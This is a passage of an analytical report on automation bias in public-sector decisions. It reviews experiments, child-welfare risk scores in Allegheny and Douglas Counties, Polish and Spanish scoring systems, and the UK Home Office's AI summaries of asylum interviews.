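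Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with a language model did better than people or models working alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have succeeded by answering what they already knew and otherwise deferring to the model. An official could do the same with the rules of a benefit scheme, which they may already know, but not with the contents of a transcript they haven't read.

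### Confidence scores and warnings

A confidence score shows how sure the software is of its answer. Reading one takes a second, so reviewers keep almost all the time the AI saves them. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, people who saw AI recommendations with confidence scores did better than either people or the AI alone, and adding explanations brought no clear further improvement.

A confidence score is only useful if it is lower when the software is more likely to be wrong, and language models can fail at this. In a test described in the earlier paper by Alessa and colleagues, small models judged whether news items were true and labelled each judgment as high or low confidence. Llama-3-8B-Instruct chose "high" at least 98% of the time, yet it correctly judged both the true and the falsified version of a story in only 18% to 19% of pairs. Newer models may be better at this, but an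 agency would have to test whether they are. Scoring the statements in a summary also doesn't reveal facts that the summary leaves out.

General warnings seem to do little. Skitka's students and the medical students in the prescribing experiment knew the machine could be wrong, yet they often followed its wrong advice. Neither experiment had a group without a warning, so the warnings may have helped a little.

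Showing reviewers a specific problem in the draft may work better. Kim and colleagues generated their explanations with ChatGPT, and three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70% of the self-contradictory wrong answers, compared with 83% of the consistent ones. The contradictions were accidental and affected only three questions, which may have differed in other ways. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could point out such inconsistencies to the user. An agency could likewise flag a summary that conflicts with its transcript, though nobody appears to have tested this on officials.

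### Accountability

Making people answer for their decisions adds no step to the review, but it works only if they spend longer checking. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) that students in a flight simulation made fewer omission and commission errors when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that accountability had no significant effect on experienced pilots. Pilots may already feel responsible for what happens in the cockpit, and officials who sign decisions may already feel responsible for their cases.

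What people have to answer for probably matters too. If a manager asks officials to explain only their departures from the draft, accountability gives them a reason to follow it. The online workers who had to type a correction whenever they rejected a figure also rejected fewer figures.

Accountability might also reduce selective adherence. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat set out to repeat their Dutch school experiment while holding some participants accountable for the decision, but their conference abstract gives no results. In the study of patrol sites, Mehrotra and colleagues told all participants that an intelligence chief would review their choices, and deducted points for wrong ones. Explanations didn't produce well-placed trust, but the study had no comparison group without this accountability,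 so it can't show whether the prospect of review helped.

### Training

Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course in AI literacy. Doctors who received some deliberately wrong advice from a language model made less accurate diagnoses than doctors who received only sound advice. The course therefore did not fully protect them from bad advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

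Unlike the other remedies, training doesn't add time to every case. The Home Office tool saves enough time on about 52 transcripts to make up for a 20-hour course, and any time it saves after that is a net gain. But officials may forget what they learned, or stop applying it when they have a backlog.

The content of the course probably matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists helping people form accurate expectations of a system as a possible remedy for automation bias, and the food-stamp caseworkers clearly lacked them. Officials could practise on real drafts from their own tool to see which types of mistake it makes and how often it leaves out something important. The agency would first have to count the tool's mistakes, and count them again whenever the supplier changed the model.

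## Records and observation of officials using risk scores

People in an experiment know that researchers are watching, and their answers don't affect real families. Agency records cover real cases over months or years, but they rarely show which of the machine's outputs were wrong. A software fault at an American child-welfare hotline made it possible to identify wrong outputs. The tools that researchers have studied through such records produce scores or categories, not text.

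### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Call workers at the child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether the county should investigate each report. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses administrative records on welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health. For each child, the tool predicts how likely the authorities are to remove the child from the home and how likely someone is to report the child again. The worker sees a single number from 1 to 20, the highest of these predictions. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

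The county later discovered that the tool had miscalculated some of its inputs. Some database queries had returned zeros where the records contained something else, so workers had seen wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the score the tool should have displayed in each case and compared it with the one the worker saw. Most displayed scores were correct or close. The analysis covers 11,802 calls between January 2015 and December 2017 and leaves out calls that the law required the county to investigate.

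No ethics board would let researchers show call workers false scores for real children, but the fault created the same conditions. Two families could have the same score, one correct and the other wrong because the tool had missed part of the family's history. Workers who simply followed the score would investigate both kinds of family equally often.

### What call workers did with the wrong scores

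Workers did use the tool. The county investigated about 45% of calls before and after August 2016, probably because it investigates as many as its staff can handle. But workers changed which families they investigated. Before the tool existed, they investigated 58% of the families that it would have labelled mandatory. Afterwards they investigated 71% of families with that label, and fewer families with low and moderate scores.

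They did not follow it blindly, though:

| Families | Share that workers investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, and this was too low | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, and this was correct or too high | Around 30% |
| Labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |

Workers investigated families whose scores were too low about twice as often as other families with similar displayed scores. Among families who should have had the mandatory label, workers investigated at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. They therefore avoided many omission errors.

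The evidence on commission errors is weaker. The highest band was the only one in which workers investigated families with overestimated scores less often, and they still investigated 57% of the families the tool had mistakenly labelled mandatory. Not all of those investigations were errors, since a family with a correct score of 17 may well need a visit.

The outcomes of the investigations suggest that the workers' choices were sound. Among investigated families with displayed scores between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the others.

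A "wrong" score in this study is one that differs from what the model should have calculated. The study therefore shows that staff made up for a computing fault, but not that they could recognise a correctly calculated score that misjudged a family. Workers don't seem to have detected the fault itself. They may have weighed the call and the family's history as they always had, and so investigated families with a worrying history whatever the score. That protects the child just as well, but an agency can't rely on it to find software faults.

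De-Arteaga and colleagues also looked for selective adherence and found none. Investigations of families who should have had the mandatory label rose for both Black and White children, slightly more for White children, and did not vary with poverty in the family's neighbourhood. They cite research on courts that found different results. In Kentucky, judges deciding bail overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for White ones. In Maryland, judges who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations tended to discount those that were too harsh, but were more likely to go along with those that were too lenient for violent offences.

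### The information that let staff resist

De-Arteaga and colleagues discussed their findings with county staff and concluded that access to the original information was a key reason for the results. Call workers still had the details of the call and could search the county's records themselves, so if the tool had counted a family's earlier reports as zero, the correct number was available in the records system. The workers had also learned to read those records and make decisions before the tool existed.

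The study couldn't test either explanation, because every worker had the same access and the researchers could not vary anyone's training. But *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), also about child abuse hotlines, supports the second one. Less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made decisions before the tool arrived. A score can be a better guide than a beginner's judgment, so closer agreement isn't necessarily worse. Still, an agency with high staff turnover will gradually lose the people who know how to do the work without the score.

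### Caseworkers who decided before they saw the score

The Allegheny records show what staff decided, but not how they reached their decisions. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzes transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of maltreatment and decided which to investigate. The county randomly gave some teams access to a tool that scores a child's risk of removal from the home within two years. A child with a score below 9 had a less than 5% chance of removal, and a child with a score of 20 had a 35% chance.

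Teams with the tool first read the family's history and the new report and discussed what to do. They opened the score only after this discussion, then made a final decision. If the score matched their view, they said something like "sounds about right" and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question a matching score.

Caseworkers found middling scores frustrating. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called such scores "useless". The screen also showed the percentage of children removed at each score, which could have helped them interpret a 12, but the teams discussed only the score.

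When a score conflicted with their decision, caseworkers usually looked for faults in the tool instead of reconsidering. They argued that it gave too much weight to the past, was too sensitive to particular risk factors such as alcohol, or lacked context, such as whether the family was already seeing a social worker. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the concerns "are from the past" and the agency had already investigated them.

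Some of these criticisms were fair, because the tool used no information from the new report. Others came from caseworkers who expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, not realizing that the model didn't use criminal records. Training had lasted three hours, and some staff admitted they hadn't read the material.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, the team had planned to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. A score of 16 led a caseworker to point out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, the team had planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, the team alerted the colleagues responsible for that case.

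The researchers also found no statistically significant relationship between scores and decisions (p = 0.72), but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate influence. Given its standard error, a score ten points higher could be associated with anything from about a third to nearly twice the odds of an investigation. In the larger randomised trial that included these meetings, caseworkers with access to the scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports.

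Researchers recommend that officials make their own decision before seeing the risk score, as a protection against automation bias. This seems to have worked in Douglas County, where staff rarely deferred to the score, but nobody established which decisions were right. Teams that accept every score they agree with and explain away most others will also reject good advice. Dutch police officers likewise trusted advice more when it matched their own judgment.

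The findings come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them.

### Snow's interviews with practitioners

In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow (2021) interviewed 13 practitioners in children's services at four sites in the United States and the United Kingdom. The sites had three different tools between them. She asked the practitioners how they used their tool and had them talk through three realistic cases. She coined "artificing" for combining a tool's output with one's own judgment, based on the economist Herbert Simon's word "satisficing", which means settling for a decision that is good enough.

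Nine of the 13 people combined the tool with their judgment, five ignored it and one deferred to it. Two people fitted more than one category. Snow counted people as combining the two if they were willing to reconsider a decision because of the tool. Seven of these nine also showed signs of bias. For example, some were more cautious about a low-risk child because they had just heard about a similar child whom the agency had wrongly dismissed.

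Snow identified five conditions that distinguished the people who combined the tool with their judgment from those who ignored it:

| Condition | People who combined | People who ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the tool | Knew many of its data sources and roughly how it worked | Knew little about either |
| View of human judgment | Limited and sometimes biased | Better than the tool |
| Value of the tool | Helped them work faster or miss less | Added nothing |
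| Influence over the tool | Several could suggest improvements | Felt that nobody acted on complaints |
| Fit with expectations | Mostly confirmed their own view | Had produced results that made no sense to them |

Snow does not consider the last condition a good reason to use a tool, and calls it a form of confirmation bias. Managers may not be able to use the other conditions as a plan, because the interviews can't show whether they are causes or effects. For example, people who already like a tool may take more trouble to understand it. Colleagues with the same training also understood the same tool very differently, so more training might not help.

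The low count for deference deserves some caution. Two of the four sites had not yet started using their tool in everyday work, so people there could only say what they expected to do. The one person who deferred had first said that the tool's warning flags would not guide her decision. Snow then described a child whom the practitioner had met and had no worries about, but for whom the tool raised five flags, and the practitioner said she would investigate at once. She may just have been cautious, as Snow suggests, but her first answer did not match what she said a few minutes later.

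### Poland's profiles for the unemployed

In two other systems, officials almost never departed from the software's result. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three "profiles" based on 24 questions. The profile determined what help a person could apply for. People in the third profile, about a third of the total, could get almost none and had no right of appeal. Counsellors could change a person's profile.

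*Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) cites ministry data showing that counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles. Almost half (49.3%) had made a change at least once, so many knew how but rarely did so. A later article, *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025), puts corrections "below 4 per cent". The familiar claim that staff changed fewer than 1% of profiles therefore holds for the ministry's early figure but may be too low for the whole period.

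Counsellors had practical reasons to accept the result. Accepting a profile took no extra work, but anyone who changed one had to type a justification, and the software displayed a reminder that the system recorded every change. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and that December the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes.

But the number of corrections leaves out much of what counsellors did. They asked most of the questions and chose the answers from a fixed list, so they could influence the result before the software calculated it. The list of obstacles to work did not include homelessness, for example, so one counsellor picked "too much competition" for homeless people whose problem was the lack of an address. Another approach was to make sure the person ended up in the third profile whatever the software calculated.

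HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article by the legal scholar Jędrzej Niklas, reports that many Polish job centre staff treated the computer as the definitive decision-maker, while others used it as one part of their assessment and some adjusted the profile to suit what the unemployed person wanted. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska conclude in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022) that staff were critical of the algorithm and worked around it without openly correcting it. *How Context Matters* attributes the way staff supervised the system to policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology, as well as to the mental limits that psychologists study.

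Nobody can say how many of the profiles were wrong, because the software did not estimate anyone's chances of finding work. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found internal documents showing that the ministry had tuned the formula to put about 20% of people in the first profile, 60% in the second and 20% in the third. The ministry later changed the targets to 15%, 70% and 15%. The law, however, required each person's profile to suit their needs.

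### Spain's scores for domestic violence

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a violent partner will attack a woman again. Her protection depends on the score and ranges from occasional discreet checks at the lowest levels to an alarm button at the highest. Spain trains officers to overrule the score when the evidence calls for it, but officials say that officers accept it about 95% of the time, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024).

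Other accounts give the same figure but may not independently confirm it. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* takes it from a 2014 study. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk*, an external audit that the ministry did not take part in, also reports 95%. The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) notes that this audit relied on limited data.

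AlgorithmWatch and The Markup both describe officers raising the score, but neither mentions officers lowering it. If officers can only raise it, the 95% includes cases in which they thought the score was too high but could not lower it.

According to the Interior Ministry, about 8% of women with a "negligible" score and 14% of those with a "low" score have reported further harm. The New York Times found that 55 of the 98 homicide victims in a judicial review had a negligible or low score. These figures show that low scores can be dangerously wrong, but they do not measure how often officers ignored evidence against a score. The 55 cases are also hard to interpret without knowing what share of all women receive such scores. If 80% do, for example, women with higher scores are still at much greater risk.

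### What an override rate can show

It is tempting to rank these agencies by override rate. Call workers in Allegheny County closed 34% of the cases labelled mandatory, while Spanish officers changed about 5% of scores and Polish counsellors at most 4% of profiles. But the same rate can come from very different reviews. Here are three imaginary offices, each of which changes 50 of 1,000 scores, an override rate of 5%:

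| Office | Wrong scores | Wrong scores changed | Right scores changed | Detection rate | Wrong results after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 200 | 50 | 0 | 25% | 150 |
| C | 50 | 5 | 45 | 10% | 90 |

Office C leaves its clients worse off than if nobody had reviewed the scores at all.

An override rate does set a limit on the detection rate if the agency knows how often the tool is wrong. Staff can't correct more errors than the total number of changes they make. If *o* is the override rate and *e* the tool's error rate, the detection rate *d* can be no higher than

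*d* ≤ *o* ÷ *e*.

Published figures put the share of profiles that Polish counsellors changed at either 0.58% or 4%. If 5% of the profiles were wrong, the counsellors openly corrected at most 12% of the errors by the first figure and 80% by the second. If 10% of VioGén's scores were too low, officers who changed 5% of all scores corrected at most half of those errors. This calculation sets no useful limit when officials change more scores than the tool gets wrong, which may be the case in Allegheny County.

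To find out more, an agency has to know which outputs were wrong. It could have experienced staff decide a random sample of cases from the full file without seeing the scores, and then compare override rates for scores that match those decisions and scores that don't. In a similar comparison, the Allegheny study found that workers closed 43% of the cases that the tool had mistakenly labelled mandatory, compared with 34% of all cases with that label. This difference is more informative than the single figure in an Associated Press report, republished by the Pulitzer Center, that staff disagreed with the scores about a third of the time.

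The agency also needs to know what officials would have done without the score, because their agreement with it doesn't prove that it influenced them. Allegheny's workers investigated 71% of the families who should have had the mandatory label, but that was only 13 percentage points more than before the tool was introduced.

Comparing years can mislead if something else changed at the same time, so a randomised trial is better. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied 4,681 reported families and let child-protection teams consult a risk score for a random selection of them. The teams consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions, which shows how much they used the score. Its effect is the difference between decisions about families in that selection and decisions about the rest.

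Later outcomes can help too, but the decision affects them. If an officer raises a woman's risk score, the police protect her, and she isn't attacked again, that doesn't show that the original low score was right.

### How a score differs from a summary

The Allegheny workers could resist a bad score partly because it contained so little information. A score of 6 includes no details about the family, so anyone who needs a reason to investigate or close the case has to look at the call and the records. But a summary contains facts and reasons, so an official can write a decision from it without opening anything else.

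If the same database fault had affected a summary instead of a score, the zeros might have appeared as "no earlier reports", or the family's history might have been left out, and nothing in the text would have prompted a worker to check the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise a similar possibility about displaying the data behind the score. Workers might have noticed the fault, or they might have trusted the display and stopped checking the original records, which would have made omission errors more likely.

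In Douglas County, teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, including about seven and a half minutes reading the family's history and the new allegations. That reading gave them their grounds for disagreeing with the score, and a summary is meant to shorten it.

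## AI summaries of asylum interviews in the UK

British asylum officials already have an AI tool that summarises interviews and reduces the time they spend reading the source record. The evidence about it comes from the Home Office's pilot, spot checks since the national rollout and an inspection of asylum offices. Nobody has measured how often officials notice a flawed summary, but the existing figures narrow the range of possible rates.

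### The two tools

The Home Office uses its Asylum Case Summarisation tool to summarise asylum interviews. A separate tool, Asylum Policy Search, answers officials' questions about an applicant's country by finding and summarising passages in the Home Office's country policy notes. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, based on a six-month investigation by the campaign group Open Rights Group, identifies OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model behind both tools. Every decision-maker got the policy search tool in July 2025, nine months before the summary tool.

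The Home Office has refused to release the prompt that sets out what a summary should contain, so outsiders can't tell which kinds of facts the designers told the model to keep.

The policy search tool is easier to check than the summary tool, which gave no references in the pilot. The search tool gives references, and officials must open the full policy note before they rely on an answer.

### What the 2024 pilots measured

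The Home Office tested each tool by giving it to one group of decision-makers while another group worked as usual. Decision-makers in both groups logged their own cases.

| | Summary tool | Policy search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May to June and September to October | October to December |
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
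| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes (32%) | 37 minutes |

The Home Office chose offices that were available to take part and did not report assigning officials to groups at random. For the policy search tool, it checked that the two groups had similar mixes of nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum. It reported no such check for the time saved by the summary tool, so some of the 23 minutes could be due to easier cases or faster officials.

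Of the 60 officials who had the summary tool in the first phase, 26 answered a survey. Most respondents (77%) said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly, and 65% wanted to keep the tool, but only 42% thought the summaries contained the right amount of information, and 23% were not fully confident in them. Ministers and Open Rights Group have both repeated the 23% as a share of the tool's users, but it probably represents six of the 26 respondents, since all four percentages match whole numbers out of 26.

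Home Office staff also marked a sample of decisions from each group using Calibre, the department's quality assurance system. A similar share passed in both groups, and the markers did not link any failures to the tool. The Home Office did not publish the size of this sample. Even if staff had marked all 429 logged cases and about half had passed, chance alone could have produced a gap of 11 percentage points between the groups, so the tool could have made decisions moderately better or worse without the pilot detecting it. Markers could trace a missing fact to the tool only by comparing the summary with the transcript.

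### A pilot with almost no errors to catch

Home Office specialists removed the 9% of summaries that they judged flawed. This protected applicants, but it also took away the summaries that would have tested whether officials would notice errors. The only errors left for officials to notice were those the specialists had missed.

The finding on decision quality therefore applies to officials whose summaries a specialist has already approved. Specialists now check only a small sample, so officials receive most summaries unchecked. The Home Office could have safely tested whether officials notice faulty summaries by giving them closed claims with a mixture of sound and rejected summaries. Colorado's labour department used old claims in its trial of drafted questions.

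None of the 11 officials interviewed after the pilot felt influenced by a summary. They thought this was impossible because the summaries did not replace any stage of the process. That reasoning is sound if officials reviewed the transcript as thoroughly as before, but the logged times raise doubts about this.

### From 72 minutes to 49

If the 23 minutes saved is 32% of the usual time, officials without summaries spent about 72 minutes reviewing a transcript (23 ÷ 0.32), and officials with summaries spent about 49. Because the published figures are rounded, either estimate could be off by two or three minutes.

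Forty-nine minutes is far longer than anyone needs to read a short summary, so officials clearly still made some use of transcripts, though they no longer did everything they had done before. At 300 words a page and 240 words a minute, reading a 35-page transcript once takes about 44 minutes, and a 50-page one about 62. So 49 minutes is enough to read the full transcript in many cases, but not when the transcript is among the longest. The Home Office has not published the average length of a transcript.

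At least three patterns of work would produce the same average:

| What officials might have done | Time per case | Would they see the police visit on page 31? |
|---|---|---|
| Read every transcript in full, but reread less and took fewer notes | 49 minutes | Yes |
| Read the summary and skipped about a third of every transcript | 49 minutes | In about two cases out of three |
| Read only the summary in a third of cases and worked as before in the rest | 5 minutes or 72 minutes | Yes in two thirds of cases, no in the others |

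The five-minute reading time for a summary is an assumption. The third pattern is the most worrying because officials might choose claims that look simple, and a summary that omits a complication makes a claim look simple. The individual logs could help to tell the patterns apart, since the third would produce two clusters of times instead of one, but the Home Office has published only the average.

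Officials may have saved time on finding their place and refreshing their memory, so Illingworth goes too far in arguing that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record. Those in the pilot described the summary as a refresher that oriented them to the claim, and it could work this way for an official who had conducted the interview. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) reports a survey of decision-makers by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, the watchdog that Tuckett heads. Of the 252 who answered, 73% said that their unit always or often used the "interview-decide" model, in which the official who conducts the interview also decides the claim.

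For the remaining claims, the official has no memory of the interview. Staff turnover makes this more likely, because decision-makers who left typically did so after about 11 months.

### The spot checks since April 2026

After the rollout, Home Office specialists began checking a sample of live summaries. According to Illingworth, who quotes replies to freedom of information requests, the specialists checked 203 summaries, of which 139 passed and 45 failed, leaving 19 unexplained.

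The 19 unexplained summaries probably received flags. Any summary that fails the first check or receives a flag goes to a second review by specialists. They had completed 56 of these reviews, and 30 of the summaries failed. Only 45 summaries had failed the first check, so at least 11 of the 56 must have reached the second review because of a flag. If all 19 unexplained summaries had flags, 64 summaries were due for a second review and eight were still waiting for one. The Home Office has not confirmed this explanation, but it is consistent with the figures.

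The failure rate depends on how one counts:

| Way of counting | Failure rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the first check, out of all 203 | 22% | 17% to 28% |
| Failed the first check, out of the 184 with a clear result | 24% | 19% to 31% |
| Failed the second review, out of all 203 | 15% | 11% to 20% |

If the second review is final and the eight outstanding summaries fail at the same rate as the others, the overall rate is about 17%. All these margins assume that the Home Office picked the summaries at random, but it has not explained how it chose them. If specialists concentrated on long or difficult transcripts, for example, the rate for all summaries would be lower.

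In the second review, 26 of the 56 summaries passed. Some had only received a flag, but specialists seem to disagree about borderline summaries even when judging them is their only task. A caseworker who looks at the same summary while deciding a claim is unlikely to do better.

Critics have focused on how few summaries the Home Office checked. Open Rights Group puts the share at 0.3%, based on the department's average of 17,515 asylum cases a month, or about 70,000 over the four months. The true number of summaries was probably smaller than 70,000. Tuckett reports that the queue for first decisions had fallen below 50,000 by November 2025. The minister Alex Norris also told Parliament on 28 April, in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that the summary tool was "not yet fully operational".

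A random sample of 203 summaries gives nearly the same margin of error for the failure rate whether it comes from 20,000 summaries or 70,000. The share sampled matters much more to applicants. If 15% of 20,000 summaries were unfit for use, 3,000 would be flawed, and a sample of 203 would contain only about 30 of them. No specialist looks at the great majority of summaries, but Open Rights Group's claim that there is "no quality assurance" is too strong, given the spot checks it also describes.

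### Why a left-out fact cannot fail a summary

The checkers' form has five criteria, but only two can make a summary fail. In the wording Illingworth quotes, a summary fails if specialists find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for consistency, meaning factual agreement with the transcript. Specialists also score relevance, which covers whether the summary leaves out the most important facts from the interview, but a low relevance score doesn't fail the summary.

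Suppose a specialist checks the summary that omits the police visit. Every sentence agrees with the transcript, so the summary scores well on consistency. It explains who the applicant is and why she fears going home, so it helps an official get oriented. The specialist notices the missing visit and gives a low score for relevance, but the summary still passes. A specialist could decide that a summary with such a gap is not useful, so the rule does not let through every serious omission, but it relies on a judgment about usefulness, which is an easier standard to meet.

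The 22% therefore mainly measures inaccurate or unhelpful summaries. The relevance scores for the same 203 summaries are the best available evidence on omitted facts, but the Home Office has not published them.

The Home Office's marking rule is defensible if officials read the whole transcript, because the summary then only introduces it. The rule is much harder to defend if officials skip parts of the transcript, because they could miss the fact that should decide the claim even when the summary passes. The Home Office has not published evidence that officials read transcripts in full.

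The rule also makes it harder to compare the live summaries with the pilot, in which specialists removed summaries for missing information as well as for inaccuracy. Unless the live checkers were stricter about accuracy, the pilot's standard would give a failure rate the same as or higher than 22%. The increase from 9% is therefore probably real, though differences between checkers or between the claims they sampled could account for part of it.

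### Seven reports in four months

Caseworkers who notice a bad summary can report it to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months, according to the reply that Illingworth cites. But the specialists found between 30 and 45 unfit summaries among only 203.

The number of reports depends on two things that nobody has measured, the detection rate and the share of noticed errors that officials bother to report. If *N* is the number of summaries, *e* the share with flaws, *d* the detection rate and *r* the share of noticed flaws that officials report, then

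reports = *N* × *e* × *d* × *r*.

With 20,000 summaries and 15% of them flawed, several combinations would produce seven reports:

| Detection rate | Flawed summaries that officials noticed | Share of these that they reported |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2,700 | 1 in 386 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 1 in 214 |
| 10% | 300 | 1 in 43 |
| 1% | 30 | 1 in 4 |

The seven reports are some evidence that officials rarely noticed errors, but they can't provide a detection rate. Officials may have noticed most errors and reported almost none of them. An official who spots a mistake can simply rely on the transcript, and writing to the inbox takes time away from the next case. Some officials may not know about the inbox, and others may not have opened their summaries at all.

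The Home Office could better estimate how often officials detect mistakes in the summaries by using those that failed its spot checks. A specialist could read the decision on each claim and see whether the official had repeated the summary's mistake. With 45 summaries, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points, which is wide but enough to distinguish a detection rate of 80% from one of 20%.

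### The ministers' case

Ministers defend the tools by pointing to what officials must do. Norris cited the duty to read all the evidence and the quality checks, and told Parliament that decision-makers cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim. In April he said that the Home Office had trained all caseworkers on the policy search tool and that it logs their questions for audit. According to Parallel Parliament, the Home Office also agreed with the Cabinet Office on its methods for evaluating the tools.

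The claim that officials cannot decide a case with the tool is true only in the narrow sense that the software does not issue decisions. An official can still write a refusal after reading only the summary. Officials are instructed not to do this, and the quality checks are the main evidence that they comply.

Those checks cover few decisions. Tuckett reports that the Home Office lowered its target for routine sampling from 3.5% of decisions to 2%, or one in 50, so the refusal that ignores the police visit would probably never be sampled. Even if it were, the marker's question might not cover the interview transcript. Norris described the question as concerning documents submitted in support of a claim, and the transcript is the Home Office's own record. Illingworth adds that Anna Turley, Norris's successor as minister, confirmed that the monthly check does not include the AI summary. A marker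 can therefore find that a decision overlooked a fact without learning that the summary had left it out.

The checks do find many poor decisions. Home Office markers score each one from 1 to 5, and the department wants at least 75% to score 1 or 2, the satisfactory grades. These are the scores that Tuckett's inspectors calculated for November 2024 to October 2025:

| Result | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
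| Satisfactory | 1,630 | 54% |
| Unsatisfactory, but outcome probably correct | 1,224 | 40% |
| Unsatisfactory and outcome probably wrong | 186 | 6% |

The Home Office's own analysis rated 62% of decisions satisfactory for the same period, and nobody could reconcile the two figures. Nearly all these decisions came before the summary tool reached most officials, so the tool did not cause the problem. Inspectors also read 102 case files and found that officials failed to explore important facts in interviews and assessed relevant facts poorly. Since unaided officials miss important facts, a summary that reliably listed those facts could improve decisions.

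### Targets and missing feedback

Whether officials check a summary depends partly on what their managers reward. In the survey by Tuckett's inspectorate in July 2025, 84% of decision-makers said that senior managers prioritised quantity, and 2% said quality. Senior managers told inspectors that they valued both equally. About 86% of decision-makers disagreed that their targets were at the right level. The Home Office raised productivity targets that month, although none of the main asylum units was meeting its quality target.

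In the simple model of checking, officials have a reason to check only if a missed error eventually has consequences for them. For asylum officials, it often has none. After the Home Office changed its casework software, it could not tell asylum units how their decisions fared on appeal. Inspectors were told to expect a fix by the end of 2025. An official who left out the police visit could have the decision overturned on appeal and never hear about it, or could have left the job by then. But the time the official spends reading page 31 leaves less time to meet that day's target.

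The caseworkers who check the summaries also have less experience than their title may suggest. In 2023 the Home Office quickly recruited over 800 decision-makers without testing their skill in analysing evidence, and 44% of survey respondents had received no mentoring. New officials are the least likely to know what a good summary should contain, though they may gain the most from having one.

The survey reflects the views of unhappy staff, 70% of whom wanted to leave within a year, and they may have exaggerated the pressure. But the Home Office's own checks also found that quality had suffered. Its casework experts sampled 47 decisions to grant asylum in August and September 2025 and found that 37 rested on too little evidence. If officials accept claims as well as refuse them on thin evidence, errors in a summary could help or harm applicants.

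### Using the policy search tool

Fewer researchers and campaigners have looked closely at the policy search tool, though it saved more time in the pilot, about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 minutes while writing the decision. Pilot users said it gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries.

Tuckett found the summary tool's effectiveness and reliability "varied" after the rollout. By July 2025, 95 of the 252 officials who answered the survey had used it. Among the 138 who rated the AI tools they had used, 52% agreed that the tools gave accurate and relevant information, 15% disagreed and the rest were neutral. These ratings cover all AI tools together, and 38 officials had used other AI tools. Inspectors found some staff had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot inappropriately in decision letters and interviews. Managers said they had dealt with these cases. AI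 text in asylum decisions can therefore also come from tools the Home Office has not approved, which neither the pilot nor the spot checks covered.

In April 2026 ministers told Parliament that specialists were still testing the policy search tool. Turley confirmed that the testing had stopped by August, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Officials can follow the tool's references, but conditions in a country change, and a model can misstate a new policy note as easily as an old one. Without tests, the Home Office depends on officials to notice such errors.

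### The campaigners' case and the legal opinion

Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit. The Home Office has no plans for an audit, on the grounds that the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration" (quoted in Illingworth). Early deployment is a reason to expect more errors, so it is at least as good an argument for an audit as against one.

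The campaigners have weaker evidence for doubting that the tools save time. Electronic Immigration Network reports their calculation that monthly first decisions have fallen by about 42% since April 2026, compared with the same period of 2025, and that the average time between interview and decision has risen by 29%. But the queue had also shrunk, so officials had fewer claims to decide, and the remaining claims may have been harder. These figures neither confirm nor refute the saving of about an hour per case that the pilots suggested for the two tools combined.

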